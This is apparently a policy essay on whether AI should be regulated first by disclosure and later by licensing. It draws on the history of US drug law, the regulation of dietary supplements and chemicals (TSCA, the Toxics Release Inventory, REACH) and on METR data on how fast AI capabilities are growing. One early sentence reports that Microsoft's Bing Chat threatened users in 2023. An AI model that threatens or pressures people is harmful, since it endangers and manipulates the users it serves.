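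An earlier paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), argues against a stronger form of waiting, in which lawmakers want proof of harm before they regulate at all. Its examples include Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. It argues that demanding evidence first can make evidence harder to get, because developers control much of it and have reasons to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a court might later see the documents. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research while their products did harm.

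As a remedy, they propose treating substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, differently from process rules, which govern how developers do it. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and find that, as of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

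This argument is strong for disclosure but much weaker for licensing. It also leaves open whether the evidence would change anyone's mind. Some fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones, and Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That reply reassures industry more than it reassures people who think stricter rules are necessary.

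Even when outside evaluators have unusually good access, the public may not see their evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers move faster. A government that relied on public disclosures would have seen the conclusions but not the redacted evidence, which is a reason to add confidential reporting.

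### How fast AI moves compared with legislation

The worked example allowed for only one period of waiting. Each further period adds 12 in expected harm and saves only 10 in licensing costs, so the x needed to make waiting worthwhile rises by 0.2. It is 0.6 after two periods, and after four periods no x is high enough.

Congress is slow. It passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock, and a new law may not take effect immediately. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would start only after 18 months.

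The time horizon is one measure of how far AI could advance in that time. METR defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, the horizon will double five times in eighteen months, so it will be 32 times as long when such a law takes effect. If a model can do a 27-hour task today, its successors could then do an 864-hour task, which is about five months of full-time work.

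The estimated doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Even if it were off by 10%, horizons would still grow by a factor of between 23 and 47 over 18 months. The horizon estimates were less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

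It is less clear how far the trend applies to other work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the trend predicted.

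A model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous, either. But the case for acting quickly doesn't depend on the fastest estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the length of tasks that models can do doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Even at that rate, it would grow almost eightfold in 18 months, and those 18 months don't include the time needed to gather evidence and pass the law.

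### The risk of writing the wrong tests into law

Rapid progress is also an argument against early licensing, because tests go out of date. In March 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do so many of the tasks that the test could hardly measure its ability. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. If Congress had passed a law in 2025 requiring a licence for any model that scored above 40 hours on that test, within about a year nobody could have said with confidence which models needed one.

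Thresholds based on cost have also become outdated. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had a $100 million threshold. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock also cite a 1992 law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They argue that such mistakes last because regulation is hard to change once a government has committed to it.

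A licence based on the wrong test could easily be worse than none. In the worked example, an early licence has to prevent more than five-sixths of the harm to be better than never licensing. A licence that tested models for biological dangers but missed cyberattacks might prevent far less than that.

Much of this is an argument against putting the details in a statute. Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency define which models a law covers, since it can change a definition faster than a legislature can. An agency could revise a licensing test in the same way, but that would not help if nobody had a good test. It would also give officials more power over an important industry, with less democratic control, a drawback Winter and Bullock acknowledge.

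The evidence may also become good enough for some dangers before others. Amodei now thinks transparency rules alone are no longer enough, largely because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed about AI's ability to attack computer systems. He wants outside testers to examine frontier models for four specific risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. He would still wait to impose stricter controls for more extreme dangers, for the same reason he gave for waiting in 2024.

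## How did American drug law move from labels to approval?

The case for waiting holds only if a mild law reveals dangers and the government then acts on them. The history of American drug law tests both conditions. In 1906, Congress passed a law that dealt mainly with labels. In 1938, it required companies to send the government safety evidence before they sold a new drug, and in 1962 it required them to wait for approval. The change took 56 years, and both stricter laws followed a disaster.

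| Law | What a company needed to sell a new drug | If the government did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | A truthful label | The company could sell at once |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | An application with evidence of safety | The company could sell after 60 days |
| Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 1962 | Approval, based on evidence of safety and effectiveness | The company could not sell |

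The first vaccines followed a different path. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a 1902 law set up something like a gatekeeper for them four years before the law on labels.

### The 1906 law and its gaps

Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879 before the 1906 Act passed, according to the FDA's *Part I*, an official history of the period. Under the Act, a drug listed in the standard pharmaceutical reference books had to meet their standards of strength, quality and purity, or state on its label how it differed. Labels could not be false or misleading, and they had to state the amount of any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. The government could seize products that broke these rules and prosecute the people responsible.

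Enforcement went to the Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's forerunner, under the chemist Harvey Wiley. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, Wiley expected government chemists to test products and explain any violations to the manufacturers, who would then comply. In practice, companies often fought back in court. The Secretary of Agriculture also weakened Wiley's authority by setting up one board to decide enforcement policy and another to advise on the safety of food additives.

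On 29 May 1911, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Johnson* that the Act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not false claims about what it could cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited therapeutic claims that were "false and fraudulent". The government therefore had to prove that a manufacturer intended to cheat its customers, and it lost several cases against worthless products.

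One of these products was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. Banbar's producer won an acquittal under the Sherley Amendment, as Cavers recounts in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the first version of the 1938 law, also identified the more basic problem that the 1906 Act did not prohibit dangerous drugs. If a drug had an accurate label and matched its stated strength, the FDA could not keep it off the market, however lethal it was.

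### Sulfanilamide and the 1938 law

In March 1933, Franklin Roosevelt's new administration assembled a small group to write a bill to replace the old law. Most of the ideas came from FDA officials, who knew from enforcing the law where it failed. The agency could not legally spend money to lobby Congress, but it could exhibit products that it lacked the power to stop. Its collection included a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman, and a worthless diabetes remedy called Banbar. A reporter called the exhibit the "American Chamber of Horrors", and the FDA's *Part II* notes that everything in it was legal.

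This was the kind of evidence that supporters of disclosure hope a mild law will produce. But after 27 years of enforcing the label law, officials still did not propose licensing in the first bill. The bill would have let the FDA act against a drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed, but only after the drug was on sale. Cavers explains that a licensing system had no chance in Congress, and that it was doubtful anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of running one.

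Even this bill met fierce opposition. Drug companies said that putting their formulas on labels would destroy their property rights. The final law required only the names of active ingredients, plus the amounts of 19 listed drugs and their derivatives. The Senate passed weakened versions of the bill in 1935 and 1937, but neither had become law by the autumn of 1937.

That June, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee had reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new treatment for infections. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments from early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa reported deaths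 to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later from a New York physician.

The agency assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the bottles. They searched sales slips, questioned 200 salesmen and recovered one bottle from a patient's grave. They retrieved all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. By the FDA's count, those six gallons killed 107 people, many of them children. The inspectors' only legal ground for seizing the drug was its name, because an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

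The label law had not revealed this danger. The label omitted the solvent, diethylene glycol, as the Act allowed. Medical journals had already published evidence that the chemical was toxic. The company could have discovered the danger by looking up the solvent or testing it on a few animals, but no law required it to do either.

Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the pending bills, since none required anyone to check a drug before sale. The bill's Senate sponsor, Royal Copeland, therefore introduced a separate measure that would have barred a new drug unless its maker held an official finding that it was "not unsafe for use". That was close to licensing, but the version that became law was milder. It required a company to submit its safety tests, the drug's composition, manufacturing methods, samples and the proposed label. The application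 took effect after 60 days unless the government refused it or extended the period to as long as 180 days.

This was premarket notification, though FDA histories usually call it premarket approval. It was still a large change. Officials could refuse an application simply because it contained too little information to show that the drug was safe, so the company now had to produce the evidence. Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, and the rules for new drugs took effect immediately, a year before most of the Act's other provisions.

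### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The 1938 Act mentioned only safety. But according to a Cato Institute article on drug regulation, FDA staff also considered effectiveness when they reviewed applications over the next 24 years, because a drug's risks made sense only in relation to its benefits. The FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, later testified that a literal reading of "safety" would have forced the agency to take nitroglycerin, sulfanilamide and drugs as valuable as insulin off the market.

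In the years before 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on drug prices, weak evidence of effectiveness and extravagant advertising claims. The FDA helped draft a reform bill, but the bill was failing in Congress.

Meanwhile, one of Frances Kelsey's first assignments as an FDA medical officer was to review thalidomide, a sedative already approved in Canada and 20 European and African countries, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which stopped the application from taking effect automatically. While the application was on hold, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of affected children worldwide at more than 10,000.

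How much credit the 1938 system deserves is disputed. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA learned of the birth defects at the same time as the public, and that the manufacturer withdrew its application once the risk became apparent. That is a fair objection to the idea that the agency found the danger itself. Even so, Kelsey's doubts about the application prevented birth defects by keeping the drug off the American market long enough for the evidence to emerge elsewhere.

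The 1938 Act's protection was also incomplete because it let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously on 10 October 1962. A company now needed the FDA's positive approval and had to provide substantial evidence that the drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. The agency had 180 days to decide. The amendments also gave the FDA control over clinical trials, required companies to report adverse reactions, and required the agency to review the effectiveness of drugs that had reached the market since 1938.

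### Evidence, expertise or disaster?

The familiar explanation is that disasters produced both laws. *Part II* says public outcry over sulfanilamide "propelled" the 1938 bill through Congress. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act, Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin write that scholars commonly say new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals.

Carpenter's longer history of the FDA puts much more weight on the agency. According to a former FDA employee's review in the magazine Asterisk, Carpenter argues that officials and their allies in Congress shaped how the public understood both disasters. The sulfanilamide deaths received limited coverage at first. Public sympathy grew after a government report described the death of a young girl. In 1962, Kefauver's subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which published it in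 July, when the reform bill was in trouble. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and the bill passed in October.

The FDA had successes to publicise. Its inspectors had recovered most of the elixir under a law that barely allowed them to, and one of its reviewers had held back thalidomide. In the 2007 introduction to *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter argues that the agency's power and its reputation supported each other. Politicians who wanted to give the agency more authority could point to what it had done with its existing powers.

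Cavers also gives reason to doubt the story of an irresistible public outcry. Writing five months after the 1938 Act passed, he suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about it. The *New York Times* had apparently put the bill on its front page once in five years, and only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers blamed the press's fear of losing advertising. Opposition to the bill also continued after the deaths. Months later, apple growers worried about limits on pesticide residues persuaded the House to let courts interfere so heavily with the new rules that the Agriculture Secretary said he would prefer to keep the 1906 Act. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the provision before the final vote.

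Cavers writes that there was seldom reason during the five-year campaign to doubt that some new law would pass. The industries depended on their customers' goodwill and did not want to be seen killing the bill, so they concentrated on weakening it. Even without the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress would therefore probably have passed a law with better labels, factory inspections and power over dangerous drugs already on sale. That law would have been much less likely to require safety evidence before sale, since no version of the bill had included this before the deaths.

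It is less clear whether the 1962 law depended on particular people and events. Clarke suggests that the legislation might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two members of Congress, but Kefauver's hearings and the reform bill came before Kelsey became famous. The FDA was also already considering effectiveness, so Congress was partly writing existing practice into law. A later Congress might have passed something similar. But the bill was failing before the thalidomide story appeared, and it passed unanimously three months later.

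The three causes shaped the new laws in different ways. Enforcing the old laws showed officials what was wrong with them, and much of the content of the new ones came from this evidence. The agency's expertise gave people reason to believe it could handle more power. The disasters determined when Congress acted, and in 1938 they also led it to add the most important provision. Evidence of harm alone had not been enough to make Congress act. When the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, called for a stronger law after the sulfanilamide deaths, he listed several other drugs that had been killing or blinding people for years.

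Much of the expertise in testing drugs also came after the FDA gained the power to approve them, so regulators began requiring tests before the science of testing was finished. According to Asterisk, the FDA wrote the phases of clinical trials into its rules and made randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, standard practice. Some companies had begun running such trials before 1962, but they became standard because the FDA demanded them.

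### Where the sequence stopped

Drugs are a favourable example for disclosure first because stronger regulation did follow. It did not follow for some other products under the same agency. The eyelash dye in the Chamber of Horrors had caused well-documented injuries, but hair-dye makers won an exemption from the 1938 Act's ban on harmful cosmetics. They could keep selling the common coal-tar dyes if the label warned that the dyes could irritate the skin and could cause blindness if used on eyelashes.

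Dietary supplements are an even clearer case. Many are pills that people take for their health, but American law treats them as a kind of food. In 1976, Congress restricted the FDA's power to limit the strength of vitamins and minerals. In the early 1990s, supplement companies feared stricter rules and campaigned against them, along with many of their customers. The campaign led to the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which confirmed that supplements do not need approval before sale.

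Under the 1994 Act, a company may say, for example, that a supplement supports normal memory, but not that it treats dementia. It must have evidence for the claim, tell the FDA about it within 30 days of starting to sell the product, and state on the label that the agency has not evaluated it. A company that uses an ingredient new to the American market since October 1994 must usually notify the FDA 75 days before sale and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe, but it does not need a favourable reply. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the government has to prove the danger.

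Ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, showed how difficult that could be. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997 but withdrew most of them in 2000 after critics attacked the evidence. Metabolife, a leading seller, had meanwhile received more than 13,000 health complaints from customers, which the law did not require it to report. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, after reports had linked them to more than 100 deaths. That number is similar to the toll from sulfanilamide, though the reports do not prove that ephedra caused every death.

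Congress responded much more mildly than in 1938. A 2006 law required supplement companies to report serious adverse events to the FDA, but not to submit evidence of safety before selling. The agency does not have a complete list of the supplements on sale. In 2019 its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, estimated that there were between 50,000 and 80,000 products, or more, up from about 4,000 when the 1994 Act passed. In 2022 Senators Richard Durbin and Mike Braun proposed requiring supplement companies to list their products with the FDA. Congress left this out of that year's legislation, although it did require cosmetics companies to list theirs. In December 2025 the FDA moved to loosen the rules on where supplement labels must carry the disclaimer.

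Supplements had an experienced regulator, evidence of harm and a widely publicised series of deaths, so those things are not always enough to bring about premarket review. Unlike with drugs, no broad bill for such review was close to passing when the deaths drew attention, and millions of customers did not want the government to restrict products they liked. Frontier AI already has far more users than supplements had in 1994, which may make a later licensing law harder to pass.

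### What carries over to AI

The 1906 Act was stronger than a disclosure duty. It punished false labels, as a disclosure law can punish false statements, but it also provided for chemical examinations and the seizure of goods, so officials could test a drug themselves and take a mislabelled one off the market. A chemist could buy a bottle in a shop and compare its contents with the label, but officials who want to check a report about an unreleased AI model need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

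This difference matters because the evidence behind the 1938 law came largely from testing products and losing cases in court. An office that only received reports would have found fewer of the old law's gaps. An AI regulator could imitate the Chamber of Horrors by regularly publishing examples of dangerous conduct that existing law allows, but finding them would require some power to investigate.

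The 1938 Act is a better precedent for preparing to license AI. Reviewing applications under the Act gave officials 24 years of practice at judging evidence before companies needed their explicit approval, and the officials' power to object gave companies a reason to answer questions. Lawmakers who want disclosure to lead to licensing could add a similar notification stage for AI models.

The move from disclosure to licensing probably could not take decades for AI, as it did for drugs. When a drug's danger was discovered late, regulators could limit the harm by collecting the remaining bottles, which is impossible once people have copied a model. Congress acted quickly in both 1938 and 1962 because a bill was already waiting. Supporters of AI licensing would need to have a bill drafted before the evidence, or a disaster, created an opening.

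A law passed in those circumstances may still focus too much on the last disaster. The 1938 Act covered the sale of untested drugs, which was how sulfanilamide had killed people, but left experimental use almost unsupervised. So thalidomide reached 20,000 Americans without ever going on sale. An AI law that applies only from public release would leave a similar gap for internal use.

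## Why did chemical reporting take forty years to become premarket review?

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 created a notification system for American industrial chemicals similar to the one drugs had in 1938, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the FDA's role. But the Act did not require companies to test their chemicals, and the EPA could demand tests only after finding reason for concern. Congress did not require the EPA to decide on every new chemical until 2016.

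Other chemical laws moved faster. In 1986 Congress created a public list of factory pollution, which influenced a much stricter law within four years. In 2006 the European Union put reporting and approval into a single law with deadlines.

### Reporting without testing

The 1976 Act covered most industrial chemicals, but not food, drugs, cosmetics or pesticides. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The EPA listed these chemicals in an inventory, and companies could keep making them. The Act allowed the EPA to review them but set no deadline or method, and by 2005 it had reviewed an estimated 2%.

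A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before starting to make a chemical that was not in the inventory. The notice gave the chemical's identity, expected production volume and intended uses, along with any test results the company already had. Only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. Tests could take more than a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had little reason to run them voluntarily.

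The EPA instead estimated a new chemical's toxicity from tests of chemicals with similar molecules. According to GAO, a 2001 industry study found that the agency's models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about algae growth in about a quarter of cases. More test results would have improved the models. But companies' standing duty to report covered only results that pointed to a substantial risk, so the EPA often didn't see the reassuring ones.

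The EPA's reviews still led to action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted, or about 11%. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after learning that the agency planned to impose controls. The EPA issued orders on more than 1,200 other chemicals, requiring workplace protections, for example, or tests once production reached a certain level. So an agency with the power to object can influence companies even when it has little data.

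But the EPA reviewed only what a company planned to do. Once production began, the company could make far more of the chemical or sell it for other uses without sending a new notice, unless the EPA had issued a special rule, as it did for about 570 chemicals. The same problem arises when developers change AI models after release.

### Proof of risk before tests

The rules for chemicals already on the market were weaker still. Before it could require tests, the EPA had to find either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. It also had to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. Then it had to write a formal rule, which could take two to ten years.

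Making the EPA show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could require testing was nearly circular, because the best evidence of danger would usually come from testing. The EPA could instead require testing based on a chemical's production and exposure, but it often lacked that information too.

GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the EPA had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals in the 14 years since the Act passed. By 2005 the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. In 1998 it looked for public data on the 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported at more than a million pounds a year. Only 7% had all six kinds of basic data needed for a first screening, and 43% had none.

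The EPA got more data by asking companies to volunteer it. In 1998 it requested basic information on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals, and companies agreed to cover all but about 300. But the agency still had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it.

About 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information that the company claimed was confidential, which the EPA generally could not share with state regulators or foreign governments. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that the EPA challenged only about 14 confidentiality claims a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims, which suggests that many others would not have survived a challenge either.

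As a remedy, GAO proposed letting the EPA require tests once production of a chemical passed a certain volume. Thresholds for computing power or spending could trigger tests of AI models in the same way. Without such a threshold, an agency might need evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon before it could require the test that would provide that evidence.

### The asbestos ruling

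Asbestos was one of the best-documented industrial causes of cancer. The EPA spent ten years on a rule to control it, reviewed more than 100 studies, and concluded that no level of exposure was known to be safe. In 1989 it issued a staged ban on almost all asbestos products, and manufacturers sued. The agency had estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 with future benefits discounted.

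In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban. The Act told the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The court read this as requiring the agency to consider each possible measure in turn, starting with the mildest, and work out its costs and benefits. The EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action, and had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save.

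The court also criticised the EPA for counting the lives saved over only 13 years and treating any later ones as an unquantified benefit. On that basis, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. The whole ban would cost much less per life saved, roughly $2 million to $5 million. The court further objected that the EPA had not assessed the dangers of substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer.

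Some of this criticism was fair, since a ban can do harm if people switch to something worse. But if a decade of work on asbestos was not enough, the EPA had little hope of banning a chemical with less evidence against it. The Act also required courts to strike down a rule that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter test than they usually apply to federal agencies. Stephenson reported that the EPA had not completed any ban or restriction on an existing chemical since the ruling. In almost 33 years it had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, which the law firm Perkins Coie lists as PCBs, chlorofluorocarbons, dioxin, asbestos and hexavalent chromium. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency did not try to ban another chemical under the old law.

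The EPA's asbestos ban failed because Congress had required the agency to prove that nothing milder would work. More disclosure would not have saved the ban, because the EPA already had plenty of evidence that asbestos kills. A licensing law puts the burden of proof on the company instead.

### Why Congress acted in 2016

GAO suggested in 1994 and again in 2005 that Congress make it easier for the EPA to act. In 2009, GAO added the EPA's handling of toxic chemicals to its list of high-risk government programmes. Congress did not fix the law until 2016.

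The pressure that finally brought reform came largely from states and customers. The 1976 Act left states mostly free to pass their own laws, and California restricted formaldehyde in pressed wood and chemicals called phthalates in toys. Perkins Coie says that industry grew more worried as more states passed laws, because companies had to comply with a confusing patchwork. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA*, the trade association's own account, adds that the public had lost confidence in the EPA's assessments and that buyers were dropping certain products. EDF, an environmental group that often opposed the industry, similarly said that lost consumer confidence had led many businesses to support a national system even if it meant tougher regulation.

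The two sides made a deal that gave the EPA stronger powers and industry stronger preemption, meaning that federal law would displace more state law. The House approved the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act by 403 votes to 12, and the Senate passed it on a voice vote. Denison, in *Why Passage of Toxic Chemical Reform Is a Really Big Deal*, calls the act the first major environmental law in more than 20 years.

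This reform came without a single famous disaster like those that preceded the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, but it depended on states being able to go further than the federal government. If the 1976 Act had stopped states from doing so, chemical companies would have had much less reason to accept a stricter federal law. An AI disclosure law that overrode state rules could remove the same pressure on AI companies.

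### A finding on every new chemical

Before the 2016 law, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA did not act within 90 days. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains that the agency must now make a formal finding on the chemical's risk before anyone can manufacture it. If the finding is late, the company has to wait. If the EPA finds that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, it must impose restrictions.

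This is close to licensing, although companies still do not have to run a standard set of tests before they apply. Congress also let the EPA order tests without first finding that a chemical might be dangerous. For existing chemicals, Congress set review deadlines and removed the "least burdensome" requirement that had defeated the asbestos ban.

The EPA has struggled to keep up with its reviews. GAO (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically finished less than 10% of its new chemical reviews on time. It had also missed most of its deadlines for existing chemicals and had trouble recruiting and training staff. The American Chemistry Council (2026) counted 446 new chemicals under review in January 2026, of which 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year. The council wants faster approvals, but its figures are consistent with GAO's. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year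 Update* (2026) also counts new uses and exemption requests, and by that measure the backlog fell only from 584 in January to 571 in June.

By 2005 the EPA had reviewed more than 40,000 submissions, but the old law let it screen most chemicals quickly and give only about 20% a full review. It now has to reach a formal finding on every submission, and despite its experience with notification, it did not have the staff for that. An AI agency could face the same problem if its budget did not grow along with its powers.

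The EPA's power over existing chemicals is still fragile. In 2020 it found that methylene chloride, a solvent, posed an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses it evaluated, and in 2024 it restricted the solvent. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) describes the lawsuit that followed as the first against the new type of rule that the 2016 law requires. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had also decided the asbestos case, threw out both the rule and the finding of risk behind it.

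Congress had kept the "substantial evidence" test, and the court ruled that the EPA had failed it. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to affect the rest of the programme. The EPA is also rewriting its 2024 restrictions on perchloroethylene, another solvent. The agency expects to finish in 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer* (2026).

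### Attempts to loosen the law

In January 2026, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) published a draft bill that would weaken the review of new chemicals. The EPA currently must act if a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. According to White (2026), who testified against the draft, the agency would instead have to show that such a risk was "more likely than not to occur", and even then it could choose not to act. For example, if the EPA thought a chemical had a 30% chance of posing an unreasonable risk, it would have to restrict the chemical under current law but could not under the draft.

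White also warned that the agency could consider only the use described in a company's notice, such as one process in one factory, even though the company could later sell the chemical anywhere. This would bring back a weakness of the 1976 law. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the draft would let the EPA exempt chemicals already approved in another member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

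A Senate draft followed in February. It combined changes to the new chemicals programme with a 20-year extension of the EPA's power to charge companies fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). The agency pays for its reviews partly with those fees, so each renewal of that power gives critics of the law a chance to seek changes to it.

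Neither draft had become law when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. A stopgap funding law had extended the fees in September, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees for longer but is unlikely to make bigger changes.

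### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which required American manufacturers to report each factory's annual releases of about 300 chemicals. The EPA published the figures, but the law gave it no power to stop a release.

The first national figures came out in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton used share prices to test whether investors learned anything new from the figures. He compared how each company's shares moved that day with how he estimated they would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. The loss was statistically significant, though small for a large company.

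In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in the same industries. Shame or fear of investors may have caused the cuts, but companies with unusually high emissions may also have had more low-cost ways to reduce them.

A 1998 study by Madhu Khanna and colleagues, which looked at chemical companies using the figures published from 1990 to 1994, was less encouraging. Companies that lost market value later released less at their own sites, but they sent more waste elsewhere, and the effect on their total waste was negligible. AI developers might similarly improve whichever test scores attract attention without making their models much safer.

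Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and the late 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this decline the inventory caused, because nobody had collected comparable figures before 1987 and the reporting duty applied to factories across the country at the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. Companies also faced other environmental laws and, from 1991, an EPA campaign for voluntary cuts in 17 chemicals.

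Some of the improvement may not have been real. The law let companies estimate their releases without measuring them. In a 2006 study, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the readings. They could check the reports this way only because the government had its own monitors.

The inventory did help bring about stricter regulation. The EPA had been able to limit hazardous air pollutants since 1970, but only one at a time, and by 1990 it had regulated just seven. The inventory showed that factories were putting about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, a figure the EPA cited to explain why the law had to change. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 listed 189 pollutants and required the EPA to base limits on what the cleanest factories in each industry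 had achieved. They also required large polluters to hold operating permits.

Congress would probably have passed some version of the amendments anyway. Acid rain and smog were major concerns, and both President George H. W. Bush and the new Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, wanted a bill. The inventory probably had the most influence on the part about toxic pollutants. It had produced a simple national total and a figure for each local factory, whereas most notices under the 1976 Act contained confidential information about chemicals that few people had heard of.

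### REACH and its deadlines

In 2006 the EU adopted REACH, its regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Stephenson told Congress that REACH takes the opposite principle to the American law of 1976 by requiring companies to show that their chemicals are safe. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and provide safety data, with more data for larger volumes. Otherwise it cannot sell the substance.

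REACH also applied to chemicals already on the market, but it gave companies up to 11 years to register them. The deadline was 2010 for the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances, 2013 for medium volumes and 2018 for the smallest.

| Stage | What happens | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration, 2008 | Companies list existing substances they may register | 143,000 substances |
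| Registration | Companies submit safety data | 21,500 substances by the 2018 deadline |
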